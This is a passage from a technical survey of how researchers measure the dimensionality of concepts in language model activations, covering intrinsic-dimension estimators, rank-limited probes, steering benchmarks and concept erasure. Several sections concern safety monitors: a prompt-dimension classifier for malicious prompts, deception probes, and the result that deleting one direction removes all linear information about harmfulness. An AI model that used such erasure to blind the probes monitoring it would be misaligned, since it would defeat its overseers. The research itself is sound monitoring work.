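Scale matters because real data are noisy. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added noise to all three coordinates. The spiral is one-dimensional, but TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99 because each point's two nearest neighbours were so close that noise determined their distances. Collecting more data can raise the estimate for the same reason. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the right answer, 2, and larger samples gave higher values. They therefore vary the scale and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate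 hardly changes. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead adapts the neighbourhood size to the data.

When the true dimension is high, the error goes the other way and the estimates are too low. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points at a time from solid balls of known dimension. Both TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator were already too low at 50 dimensions, and they fell further below the true value as the dimension rose. Adding more texts helps little, because halving the typical distance between neighbours in *D* dimensions requires 2^*D* times as many points, which is about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and 10¹⁵ times as many in 50. Researchers therefore usually treat a neighbour-based estimate as a lower bound.

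### The rise and fall across layers

The main study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), presented at ICLR in 2025. They applied GRIDE to five models of width 4,096, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, using last-token activations from samples of 10,000 passages, each 20 tokens long. They chose *k*, usually about 32, from a range where the estimated dimension was roughly constant, and halving or doubling *k* made little difference.

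The estimates were on the order of 10 at every layer. In four of the models, they rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the estimates stayed low throughout. In Pythia, the peak grew during training.

They interpret the peak as a phase of abstraction, in which the model replaces information about wording with information about syntax and meaning. To test this, they trained small neural-network probes at each layer. As the dimension rose, the probes became less accurate at recovering the length of a passage or whether it contained a particular word. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words or an implausible order of events was at or near its highest within the peak. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak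 went with better next-token prediction (rank correlation 0.65, *p* = 0.01). The link between a higher peak and better prediction was less clear (−0.46 with prediction error, *p* = 0.09). The evidence is correlational, and the 15 combinations come from only five models.

In a result directly relevant to monitors, they found that linear classifiers for toxicity and film-review sentiment reached full accuracy within the peak in estimated dimension. The classifiers kept that accuracy as the dimension fell, so the drop in dimension was not what made the concepts linearly readable.

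In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) found a similar curve for multiple-choice questions in a study of 28 open models. The dimension of the vectors that each layer's feed-forward part adds to the activation rose and then fell, while the dimension of the activation itself changed more smoothly. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. On one set of science questions, they used the model's final matrix to read answers from each layer, and accuracy rose most sharply just after the dimension peaked. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the dimension at the last layer. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between dimension and decisions as correlational. Among models that beat the baseline, they found no correlation between the last layer's dimension and accuracy.

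### What the estimates respond to

Small changes in grammar can alter the estimate. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues applied TwoNN to matched sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, 2026). One set of sentences joined four clauses with either "and" or "that", where "that" nests each clause inside the one before. The nested sentences had a higher dimension from around the middle-layer peak in dimension onwards. Sentences with a relative clause in the middle had a higher dimension than those with one at the end, but only up to the peak. After the peak, the order reversed in four of the models. Ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones.

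These are differences between closely matched sentences. The absolute values largely followed text length, and were highest for passages of 100 words, lower for sentences of 18 words and lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words. This agrees with *Priors in Time*, which reports that dimension rises along a text.

The choice of points can reverse a result. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured the dimension of the cloud formed by all the tokens in a prompt, for 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each. They too found a peak in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the tokens raised it. Cheng and colleagues, who compared the last tokens of many texts, had found that shuffling removed the peak.

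Viswanathan and colleagues also built a monitor from the estimates. They computed a prompt's dimension at every layer and trained a linear classifier on the resulting numbers. It separated malicious from benign prompts with 90–95% accuracy before the model had produced any output, and outperformed two widely used safety classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on the same data. It takes more computation than an ordinary linear probe because it uses the distances between tokens at every layer. To get reliable estimates, they chose prompts of at least about 500 tokens for their geometric measurements, and many requests to a chatbot are shorter than that.

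In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that the estimate also depends on the make-up of the dataset. They always used 10,000 passages but varied the number of different final words from 1 to 10,000. Passages that end in the same word tend to have similar last-token activations, so they form clusters. With *N* passages and *m* different final words, each word has *N*/*m* passages. The farther of the two neighbours used in GRIDE, the *k*-th nearest, can therefore belong to the same word only if *k* is smaller than *N*/*m*. Below that limit, the estimate describes how one word varies between contexts, which the paper calls the local regime. Well above it, in the global regime, the estimate describes how different words are arranged.

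The switch should therefore begin at *m* = *N*/*k*, or 625 words for *k* = 16 and about 20 for *k* = 512. It did so at all six scales in Qwen3-8B and in seven other models. As the number of words increased, the dimension fell in the local regime and rose in the global regime. In the early and middle layers, nearly all neighbours had the same final word. By the last layers, that share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the datasets with the most varied words.

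At *k* = 128, nouns seemed to have a much higher dimension than prepositions in almost every layer of Qwen3-8B. However, the sample contained over 2,600 nouns, with fewer than four passages each on average, and about 43 prepositions, with more than 230 each, so the comparison was mostly between the global regime and the local one. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The middle-layer peak appeared in both regimes, which suggests that it isn't an artefact of vocabulary. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only near the switch between regimes, and they attribute it to the switch itself.

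### The critique by Schulte and Rügamer

All these studies treat the estimate as a measurement of a dimension that the activations really have. Schulte and Rügamer argue that it is not one, even approximately. Their argument begins with what the estimators aim at. As the sample grows and neighbours get closer, TwoNN, the maximum likelihood estimator and GRIDE all approach the *pointwise dimension*, the rate at which the probability inside a ball shrinks with its radius:

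$$D(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log P(\text{ball of radius } r \text{ around } x)}{\log r}$$

The next step is a theorem that *Lipschitz* functions can't increase pointwise dimension. A function is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor *L*. It therefore sends a ball of radius *r* around *x* into a ball of radius *Lr* around the output, so the second ball holds at least as much probability as the first. As *r* shrinks, the constant *L* stops mattering, so the pointwise dimension of the output can't exceed that of the input. It can be lower, as when the function flattens a sheet into a line.

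Nearly all the components of a neural network are Lipschitz. Standard attention, which mixes information between tokens, is not Lipschitz in general, but it is when its inputs are bounded. Lipschitz functions cannot raise dimension, so the true dimension should never rise from layer to layer. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and image classifiers. If the true dimension never rises, the estimates rank these layers wrongly, which contradicts the common defence that they are too low but still show which layers have more dimensions.

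This step has a gap for language models. The theorem compares a layer's output with its whole input, but the estimates use only the last token's activation, which the layer also computes from earlier tokens' activations. Suppose a text has two tokens whose activations vary independently, each along its own line. The last token's activation varies in one dimension before the layer mixes in the first token's, and can vary in two afterwards. The theorem only guarantees that the last token's dimension does not exceed that of the whole sequence. The contradiction is clearer in convolutional image classifiers, where each layer computes its output from the complete output of the previous layer. Schulte and Rügamer found rising estimates in these classifiers even within a single class of images.

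A second argument shows that, for text, the dimension is zero at every layer of every language model. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so all possible prompts can be put in a numbered list, and so can the activations they produce. Each activation that occurs therefore has some probability *c* above zero, and any ball around it has probability at least *c*, however small the ball. As the ball shrinks, the numerator in the definition stays bounded while the denominator grows without limit, so their ratio goes to zero.

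If the estimates don't measure the true dimension, something else must produce their consistent shape. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If distances of 10 and 12 become 20 and 22, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1, which nearly doubles the estimate. Width can't explain this because it is the same at every layer. The angles between activations can't explain it either, because their average cosine stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. The remaining candidate is the entropy of the variance spectrum, which follows the estimates in both image and language models. The rise in the estimates may therefore mean that the variance is spreading more evenly over the available directions. The evidence for this is that the two curves look very similar, but no proof connects them.

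### Dimension at a finite scale

Defenders of the estimates can reply that no experiment takes the limit in the definition. Facco and colleagues illustrated this in 2017 with a molecule of *N* atoms. In the limit, its possible shapes have 3*N* dimensions, but most of those are so stiff that the atoms hardly move along them. A useful estimate counts the "soft" directions, in which the shapes differ noticeably. Similarly, an estimate from 10,000 prompts describes how their activations are arranged at the distances that separate them, which can be informative even if the limit is zero.

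On this reading, the estimate can rise across layers. Suppose points are spread over a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide, with neighbours about 0.01 units apart. TwoNN estimates a dimension near 1. If a layer stretches the strip's width a thousandfold, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The pointwise dimension is 2 throughout, and the stretching is Lipschitz with *L* = 1,000. The stretching also spreads the variance more evenly, so the entropy rises with the estimate, as Schulte and Rügamer observed.

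The reply is sound, but it changes what the number means. A finite-scale estimate applies only to a particular combination of model, texts, sample size and *k*. Such estimates can be used to compare cases where only one of these changes, such as ordinary and shuffled text, but not to claim that a concept has a dimension of 10 in Llama-3-8B. If the aim is to describe how widely the variance spreads across layers, the entropy measures this directly.

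*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) treats the activations after the embedding layer as points on a smooth surface. It reports an intrinsic dimension of 1–3% of the width in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These low estimates are compatible with such a surface but can't establish that it exists, because the formulas used to estimate dimension return a number for almost any set of points.

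### Curved and flat dimension

Even an exact estimate of intrinsic dimension would not determine how many directions a linear probe needs. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle locates any point on it, but it spans two directions. If the four quarters of the circle have different labels, a probe needs both directions to tell them apart. Any single direction gives the same score to points that mirror each other across it, so the scores of at least two quarters overlap. In some models, the days of the week lie on such a circle.

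A more winding curve can span any number of directions. Let *t* run from 0 to 2π and put

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \ldots,\ \cos mt,\ \sin mt)$$

This is still a curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But if *t* is spread evenly, the points have a variance of ½ along each of the 2*m* axes and no two coordinates correlate, so the participation ratio is 2*m*. With *m* = 2,048, one closed curve varies equally along all 4,096 axes of a space with as many dimensions as Llama-3-8B's activation space. TwoNN would estimate a dimension of 1 only if the sample were dense enough to follow the curve's bends, which would take well over 10,000 points.

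The number of directions a curve spans also determines which labels a linear probe can detect. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a linear probe with one cut-off can separate a single arc from the rest, but it can't detect a concept that applies on three separate arcs. The winding curve with *m* = 3 also has intrinsic dimension 1, but its coordinate cos 3*t* is positive on exactly three arcs, so a probe that uses only this coordinate perfectly detects a concept that applies on those arcs.

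A high intrinsic dimension doesn't prevent a linear probe from working either. In the invented tense example, adding a thousand independent directions of variation unrelated to tense would raise the intrinsic dimension by a thousand, but the probe would still need only the first entry.

The two kinds of count can differ widely in real models. Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of Llama-3-8B's activations to be on the order of 10. In the middle layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Li and Subramani needed 240 principal components to explain half of the variance. The two studies used different texts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Curvature could explain the gap, as could the tendency of neighbour-based estimates to be too low. An analyst who kept only ten principal components because of the first estimate would discard more than half of the variance.

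## Limiting how many dimensions a probe may use

A researcher can also measure a concept's dimension using the labels of a concept dataset, which variance spectra and nearest-neighbour estimates ignore. The researcher trains a probe that can use only *k* dimensions of the activation, records its accuracy on held-out texts, and repeats this for larger values of *k*. If the accuracy levels off at *k* = 40, the researcher might infer that the concept takes up about 40 dimensions. Whether that inference is valid depends on how the researcher imposed the limit and on how many values the labels have.

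### Two ways to impose the limit

A *component-limited* probe works on compressed activations. The researcher picks *k* perpendicular directions, usually the leading principal components, and stacks them as the columns of a matrix *V*. Each activation *x* becomes a list of *k* numbers, *V*ᵀ*x*, and a probe with *k* weights *u* scores the list:

$$u^\top (V^\top x) = (Vu)^\top x$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of all *d* entries of the activation, with weights *Vu*. A yes-or-no probe with 80 parameters therefore scores activations along one direction, like any other linear probe. The limit only requires that direction to be a combination of the 80 components. After an engineer computes *Vu* once, the probe needs *d* multiplications per token, the same as an unrestricted one, so the limit doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the monitor.

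A *rank-limited* probe is useful for concepts with several values. A linear probe for *K* values has one weight vector per value, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix *W*. The researcher forces *W* to be a product *AB*, where *B* has only *k* rows, so that the probe depends on the activation *x* only through the *k* numbers *Bx*. Training on the labels determines the *k* directions given by the rows of *B*, whereas in a component-limited probe the researcher fixes the directions beforehand, usually by variance.

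Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to limit a probe's rank rather than the number of principal components it may use. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models always produce the same output scores, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Such a map can't change the rank that a probe needs, but it can change the principal components. Suppose the second model stores one low-variance coordinate at 1,000 times the first model's scale, and its final matrix divides that coordinate by 1,000. Both models produce the same text, but in the second this coordinate may dominate the first principal component. A probe limited to one component could therefore succeed on one model and fail on the other.

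Rank-limited probes became well known through the *structural probe*, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published in 2019 to look for a sentence's grammatical tree in a model's activations. For two words with activations *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, the probe computes

$$\| B(h_i - h_j) \|^2$$

and training adjusts *B* until the result is close to the number of steps between the two words in the tree. The number of rows in *B* limits the rank. Lee and Kondor cite this probe as evidence that a single direction does not naturally capture syntax, although a quadratic formula can.

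### What a control task rules out

A probe with enough parameters may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which only the probe can learn, to test for this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the problem using the word "walk". A part-of-speech probe could learn that this word is usually a verb, and do the same for every other common word, without using anything the model has learned about grammar. The control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising the words.

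*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control, its selectivity is 25 points. A larger probe that scores 96% and 90% has a selectivity of only 6 points, and memorisation could easily explain its extra point of accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

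A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions. Some positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well just by inferring the position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with average AUROC margins of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

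*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language, because "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best model for such a task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity can be low just because a model represents each word's identity clearly.

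### Four concepts at 20, 40, 80 and 4,096 dimensions

Abdelwahab and colleagues limited the number of dimensions a probe could use as a different kind of control. A probe with few parameters has little capacity to learn a concept by itself. They argue that if such a probe stays accurate when the activations are heavily compressed, the activations must encode the concept.

The team tested ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, with between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. All four datasets consist of matched pairs, like those described for ambition, and use templates from a pool of 30,000 passages in Project Gutenberg e-books. One prompt told GPT-4o to keep the template's order of subject and verb but make the concept obvious. Another asked for a text unrelated to the concept, and not even related to its opposite. The setting changed every five examples, for instance from the workplace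 to sports or social media. The team then removed pairs in which either text named the concept, using word stems such as "aspir" and "jealous". GPT-4o labelled the final examples. In earlier tests, its labels had matched human labels on 98% of examples for ambition, 93% for envy and 92% for each of the other two concepts.

The principal components came from the template texts, so neither the labels nor the generated examples influenced them. The team compressed the last token's activation to *k* components, trained five probes on 70% of the examples and averaged their accuracy on a held-out 20%. These are the results for layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, in percent:

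| Concept | 20 | 40 | 80 | All 4,096 | Increase in errors from all to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 | 2.2 times |
| Investigation | 61 | 73 | 79 | 90 | 2.1 times |
| Democracy | 72 | 74 | 80 | 96 | 5 times |
| Envy | 74 | 82 | 87 | 95 | 2.6 times |

Cutting the ambition probe to 80 dimensions raises its error rate from 9% to 20%. Accuracy falls less at the last layer, where the four probes reach 87–92% with 80 components and 92–95% with all of them. Even there, their error rates rise by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

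Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that limiting the probe's size "does not significantly impact performance", and therefore that the probe does not learn the task independently. The results support the second conclusion better than the first. A probe with 80 weights can't memorise the roughly 8,300 training examples for ambition, so its 80% accuracy on unseen texts must come from something in the activations. But performance drops a lot. If the scores within each class are normally distributed with the same spread, 80% accuracy means that the class averages are 1.7 standard deviations apart, and 91% means 2.7. For democracy, the separation falls from 3.5 to 1.7.

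Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on random labels and tested them on correctly labelled texts, where accuracy was about 50%. This control is weaker than it looks, because random labels contain no information about the true ones, so accuracy would be about 50% however much the probe memorised. Hewitt and Liang avoid this problem by also testing on the random labels, which a probe can predict for words it saw in training. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns in the generated texts may still reveal the label. Averaging the word vectors before any layer had processed them already gave 87% accuracy on ambition.

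The results also do not show that ambition has 80 dimensions, or any other number. Each probe uses one direction, and the curve shows how much of the useful signal lies in the leading components of old prose. Those components are at least better than random ones. If the scatter within each class were equal in all directions, limiting the probe to 80 random directions out of 4,096 would reduce its accuracy from 91% to about 57%.

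Accuracy can also rise when dimensions are removed. In the first layer of Llama-3-8B, the democracy probe scored 88% with 80 components and 79% with all 4,096. In the first layer of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, it scored 79% with 80 components and 68% with all 896. The full activations can't contain less information, because an unrestricted probe can compute anything a restricted one can. A probe with thousands of weights and about 7,200 training examples probably fitted accidental patterns in the training data. Increasing *k* therefore gives the probe more information but also makes it harder to train, so accuracy can plateau where the two effects balance, even if the remaining dimensions contain more signal.

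### Why some curves are flat

Other studies report much smaller losses. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy over all layers varies by at most 5 percentage points as the number of components goes from 4 to 64, so the choice of 16 did not drive the paper's results. The comparison stops at 64, and further components may still hold signal. Taking the best layer at each setting can also hide a loss in other layers, and in the ambition results the loss depended heavily on the layer.

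*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares a probe limited to the 100 leading components with one that uses the full width. On English social-media text, the limited probe scored 0.957 and the full-width probe scored 0.963. Both scored 1.000 on four other kinds of text. For this task, the leading components contain nearly all the information a linear probe can use.

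The right limit also depends on the type of probe. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that a difference-in-means probe did about as well with the first 64 components as with the full activation. It argues that later components explain too little variance to add much signal, and it uses 64 components for logistic regression as well. Applying the same limit to logistic regression is risky because difference in means makes poor use of low-variance directions even when they are informative.

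Suppose two classes differ by 10 units along the first component, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class, and by 1 unit along the hundredth, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference in means is (10, 1), so a probe that uses it as its direction depends almost entirely on the first component. If the variation within each class is normal and independent across components, this probe classifies 69% of the texts correctly with or without the hundredth component. Logistic regression can give the hundredth component more weight and classify over 99% correctly. An analyst who checked only the difference in means would conclude that the hundredth component was useless.

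Something like this happens in some real models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), a probe for ten languages did no better than chance in the middle layers of some models when it used the components covering 98% of the variance, while a probe on the remaining components was at least 99% accurate.

### The limit set by the labels

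Suppose a researcher avoids principal components and lets training choose the directions. The number of values in the labels still limits how many directions a linear probe can use, just as it limits the separation. A probe for *K* values computes one score per value,

$$s_c = w_c^\top x + b_c, \qquad c = 1, \ldots, K$$

and chooses the value with the highest score. Let *w̄* be the average of the *K* weight vectors, and replace each weight vector by

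$$v_c = w_c - \bar{w}$$

This lowers all *K* scores by the same amount, *w̄*ᵀ*x*, so the same value wins for every activation. The probabilities that the probe assigns to the values don't change either, because they depend only on differences between scores. But the new vectors add up to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others:

$$v_K = -(v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_{K-1})$$

The *K* vectors therefore span at most *K* − 1 dimensions. Moving an activation in a direction perpendicular to all of them doesn't change the probe's choice, so the probe uses at most *K* − 1 dimensions of the activation.

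With two values, *v*₂ is −*v*₁, so a yes-or-no linear probe has rank one whatever the model, layer or concept. If a researcher trains such a probe for deception, it will find a single direction because the labels have only two values, even if the model represents deception in a hundred dimensions. The experiment can show how accurate that direction is.

A linear probe trained on yes-or-no labels can miss part of a concept that depends on two directions. Suppose a model tracks whether each of two speakers is lying, using one direction per speaker, and conversations fall into four equally common clusters at the corners of a square. The probe has to detect whether exactly one speaker is lying, which is true at two opposite corners. It uses one direction and classifies at most 75% of the conversations correctly. If each corner has its own label, a linear probe can use two directions and classify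 all of them correctly.

Lee and Kondor found a real case of this kind, a task about agreement between tokens in the Pythia models. They compared linear probes with probes that multiply two weighted sums of the activation and add a third. The second type can use three directions for a yes-or-no question, and its AUROC was 16.8 to 20.0 points higher, depending on model size.

The limit rises with the number of values a concept can take, but it usually remains far below the number of dimensions the activations spread across. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to identify which of 11 positions in a list held the requested item. Such a probe can use at most ten dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models they studied, the effective rank of the activations for a 2,000-token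 text peaked at about 1,150.

A limit on the probe's dimensions can also end up being reported as the concept's dimension. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* defines the subspace of a concept with *C* classes as the *C* − 1 leading directions of the probe's weights, after subtracting their average. This definition is reasonable for comparing training checkpoints, as the paper does, but the number of classes in the labelling scheme determines the subspace's rank.

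### Concepts with many values

When *K* is large, a count well below *K* − 1 can be informative. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes a method that sets the count from the data. It averages the activations for each value and keeps only the directions along which these averages vary more than chance would explain. It then compares the largest variance outside the chosen subspace with the noise level that random-matrix theory predicts. It also tests whether the activations form a known shape within the subspace, and reports no shape if the best candidate's correlation with the concept's values is below 0.5. A concept counts as decodable if the method keeps at least one direction, which is a weaker requirement than good accuracy on held-out texts.

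Some concepts need many directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) studies a small model of width 512 that tracks the board in Othello. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, so linear probes for the whole board can use up to 2 × 64 = 128 dimensions. The paper has the probes share structure by giving each square a vector of 52 numbers and each state a vector of two. The resulting probe has nearly perfect accuracy and can use at most 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions of the activation.

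A linear probe for the seven days of the week can use up to six dimensions, and one for the twelve months up to eleven, but the circles that Engels and colleagues found for days and months span only two. To test whether models calculate with these circles, the team used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 day problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125.

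To locate the circle for these prompts, they reduced the activations at the day or month token to five principal components, which limited overfitting. For the days, they then trained a linear map from those five numbers to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

where α is the number of the day. For months, they divided by 12 instead of 7. The map has two outputs by design, so the experiment did not measure the dimension by trying different ranks. The evidence that two dimensions matter comes from an intervention. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. It usually worked better than replacing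 all five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation alone.

The circle also represents values between the seven days. In Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on Tuesday" lies towards Monday, and the one for "very late on Tuesday" lies towards Wednesday. The full representation may take up more than two dimensions. In the features that Engels and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 without labels, a further direction tracked intensity and changed the circle's radius, so they suggest the overall shape is closer to a cone. A model can also have a circle without using it well. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 day problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

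Engels and colleagues found few other clear examples of features with several dimensions. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their search missed them.

### Steering with subspaces of different rank

MAxBench, the September 2026 benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, compares subspaces of different rank for six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It covers ten methods for finding a concept's representation and tests the multi-dimensional ones at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, or up to 4 for days. Most of these methods describe a concept by an *affine subspace*, a set of points of the form

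$$s = Lq + b$$

where the columns of *L* are the *k* directions, *q* holds the coordinates along them, and the *offset* *b* is the average activation for the concept. The test draws random points from the subspace and mixes them into the model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. A language model then judges whether the answers mention the concept, read fluently and follow the prompt. The final score, from 0 to 2, also rewards variety, so a method that made the model write about lions every time would lose points.

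On Gemma-3-1B, the five methods that use affine subspaces had average scores of 1.54 to 1.59, with the best rank chosen for each concept. The two methods that use a single direction averaged 1.04 and 0.68. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not capture concepts with many values well. But the single-direction methods also lack an offset, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. When the team varied only the rank of the affine subspaces, the scores hardly changed, with slight gains at higher ranks for some concepts. When they removed the offset, the scores fell clearly in all four models they tested. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the offset and would probably remain at rank one.

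Another baseline chose no particular directions and drew points evenly all around the concept's average activation. On Gemma-3-1B, it scored 1.39, well above both single-direction methods. The model's answers were about as varied as with the affine subspaces but mentioned the concept less reliably. This baseline did much worse on the other three models, so the choice of directions matters there too.

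Curvature made less difference than the offset. For days of the week, the team also fitted a closed curve through the seven averages. The curve scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, the highest of any method, but 1.71 on Llama-3.1-8B, below all five affine methods. Asking the model to mention a day scored 1.86 on Llama-3.1-8B, higher than every intervention.

These scores measure how well a representation steers a model's output, and the results don't carry over directly to detection. In steering, the offset moves the activation to a region where the model writes about animals or countries. In a linear probe, subtracting an offset from the activation changes every score by the same amount:

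$$w^\top (x - b) = w^\top x - w^\top b$$

The last term is a constant, so it shifts the cut-off but doesn't affect the AUROC. The flat scores across ranks don't show how many directions a detector needs. Moving a model's activations close to the average for animals may be enough to make it write about animals, but a detector has to separate text about animals from all other text.

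## Removing directions and probing again

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept finds one direction, but other directions may encode the concept too. To look for them, researchers can delete the probe's direction from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance. They then use the number of rounds as a count of the directions that encode the concept. Counts for similar concepts range from one to several hundred, largely because researchers choose the direction to delete in different ways.

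### Iterative nullspace projection

The best-known version of this test is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. They wanted to remove information such as gender from word vectors and text representations, so that later classifiers couldn't use it. For a yes-or-no concept, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations and scale its weights to a unit vector *w*.
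2. Replace each activation *x* by *x* − (*w*ᵀ*x*)*w*. This sets the probe's weighted sum to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to *w* unchanged.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and delete its direction in the same way.
4. Stop when a new probe can't beat a guess that always names the most common class.

Each new probe is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the edited activations no longer vary along the deleted directions. So *n* rounds remove *n* dimensions. For a concept with more than two values, the probe uses more than one direction and each round deletes all of them, so the total rises faster.

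Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates today's language models. They used the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier initially separated the male and female words perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. They concluded that the gender subspace is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". But they had chosen the gendered words by how far each vector lies along a single direction, the difference between "he" and "she". INLP therefore found dozens of additional directions that predict labels determined by just one.

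Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They found that deleting the difference in means once had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP had also seemed to improve the word vectors, raising their agreement with human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by deleting the difference in means and then some random directions, which suggests that INLP's later rounds acted largely like random deletions.

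Some researchers still use the larger counts as measurements. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) train perpendicular probes for variables such as speed and direction of motion until performance approaches chance, and treat the number of probes as the variable's dimensionality.

### Why one deletion is always enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, that the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The result holds for expected loss under any loss function that is convex in the probe's score, including those used in logistic regression and least squares.

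To prove this for two classes, let μ₀ and μ₁ be the class averages, and let the probe's score be *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*. Suppose first that both averages equal μ. Then the average score in each class is *w*ᵀμ + *b*. If the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score, so the probe does no better than always guessing *w*ᵀμ + *b*.

Now suppose the averages differ by δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Code the labels *y* as 0 and 1, and let *p* be the share of ones, which is also the best constant guess under squared error. Take the probe *p* + εδᵀ(*x* − μ), where μ is the average of all activations and ε is a small positive number. Its expected squared error minus that of the constant guess is

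$$-2\varepsilon\, p(1-p)\,\|\delta\|^2 + \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\delta^\top x)$$

For small enough ε the first term outweighs the second, so this probe beats the constant guess.

The two averages differ only along δ, so deleting that one direction makes them equal. One deletion is therefore enough for any yes-or-no concept, in any model and on any dataset. For a concept with *K* values, the averages differ along at most *K* − 1 directions, so *K* − 1 deletions are enough. The same limit applies to what a linear probe can read.

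Algebra therefore guarantees that removing one direction can erase all linear information about harmfulness, and the same is true of labels assigned by coin flip. For a concept with more than two values, the number of dimensions removed mostly reflects the labelling scheme. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, their method removed 17 dimensions. After INLP had removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

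### Two counts for the same data

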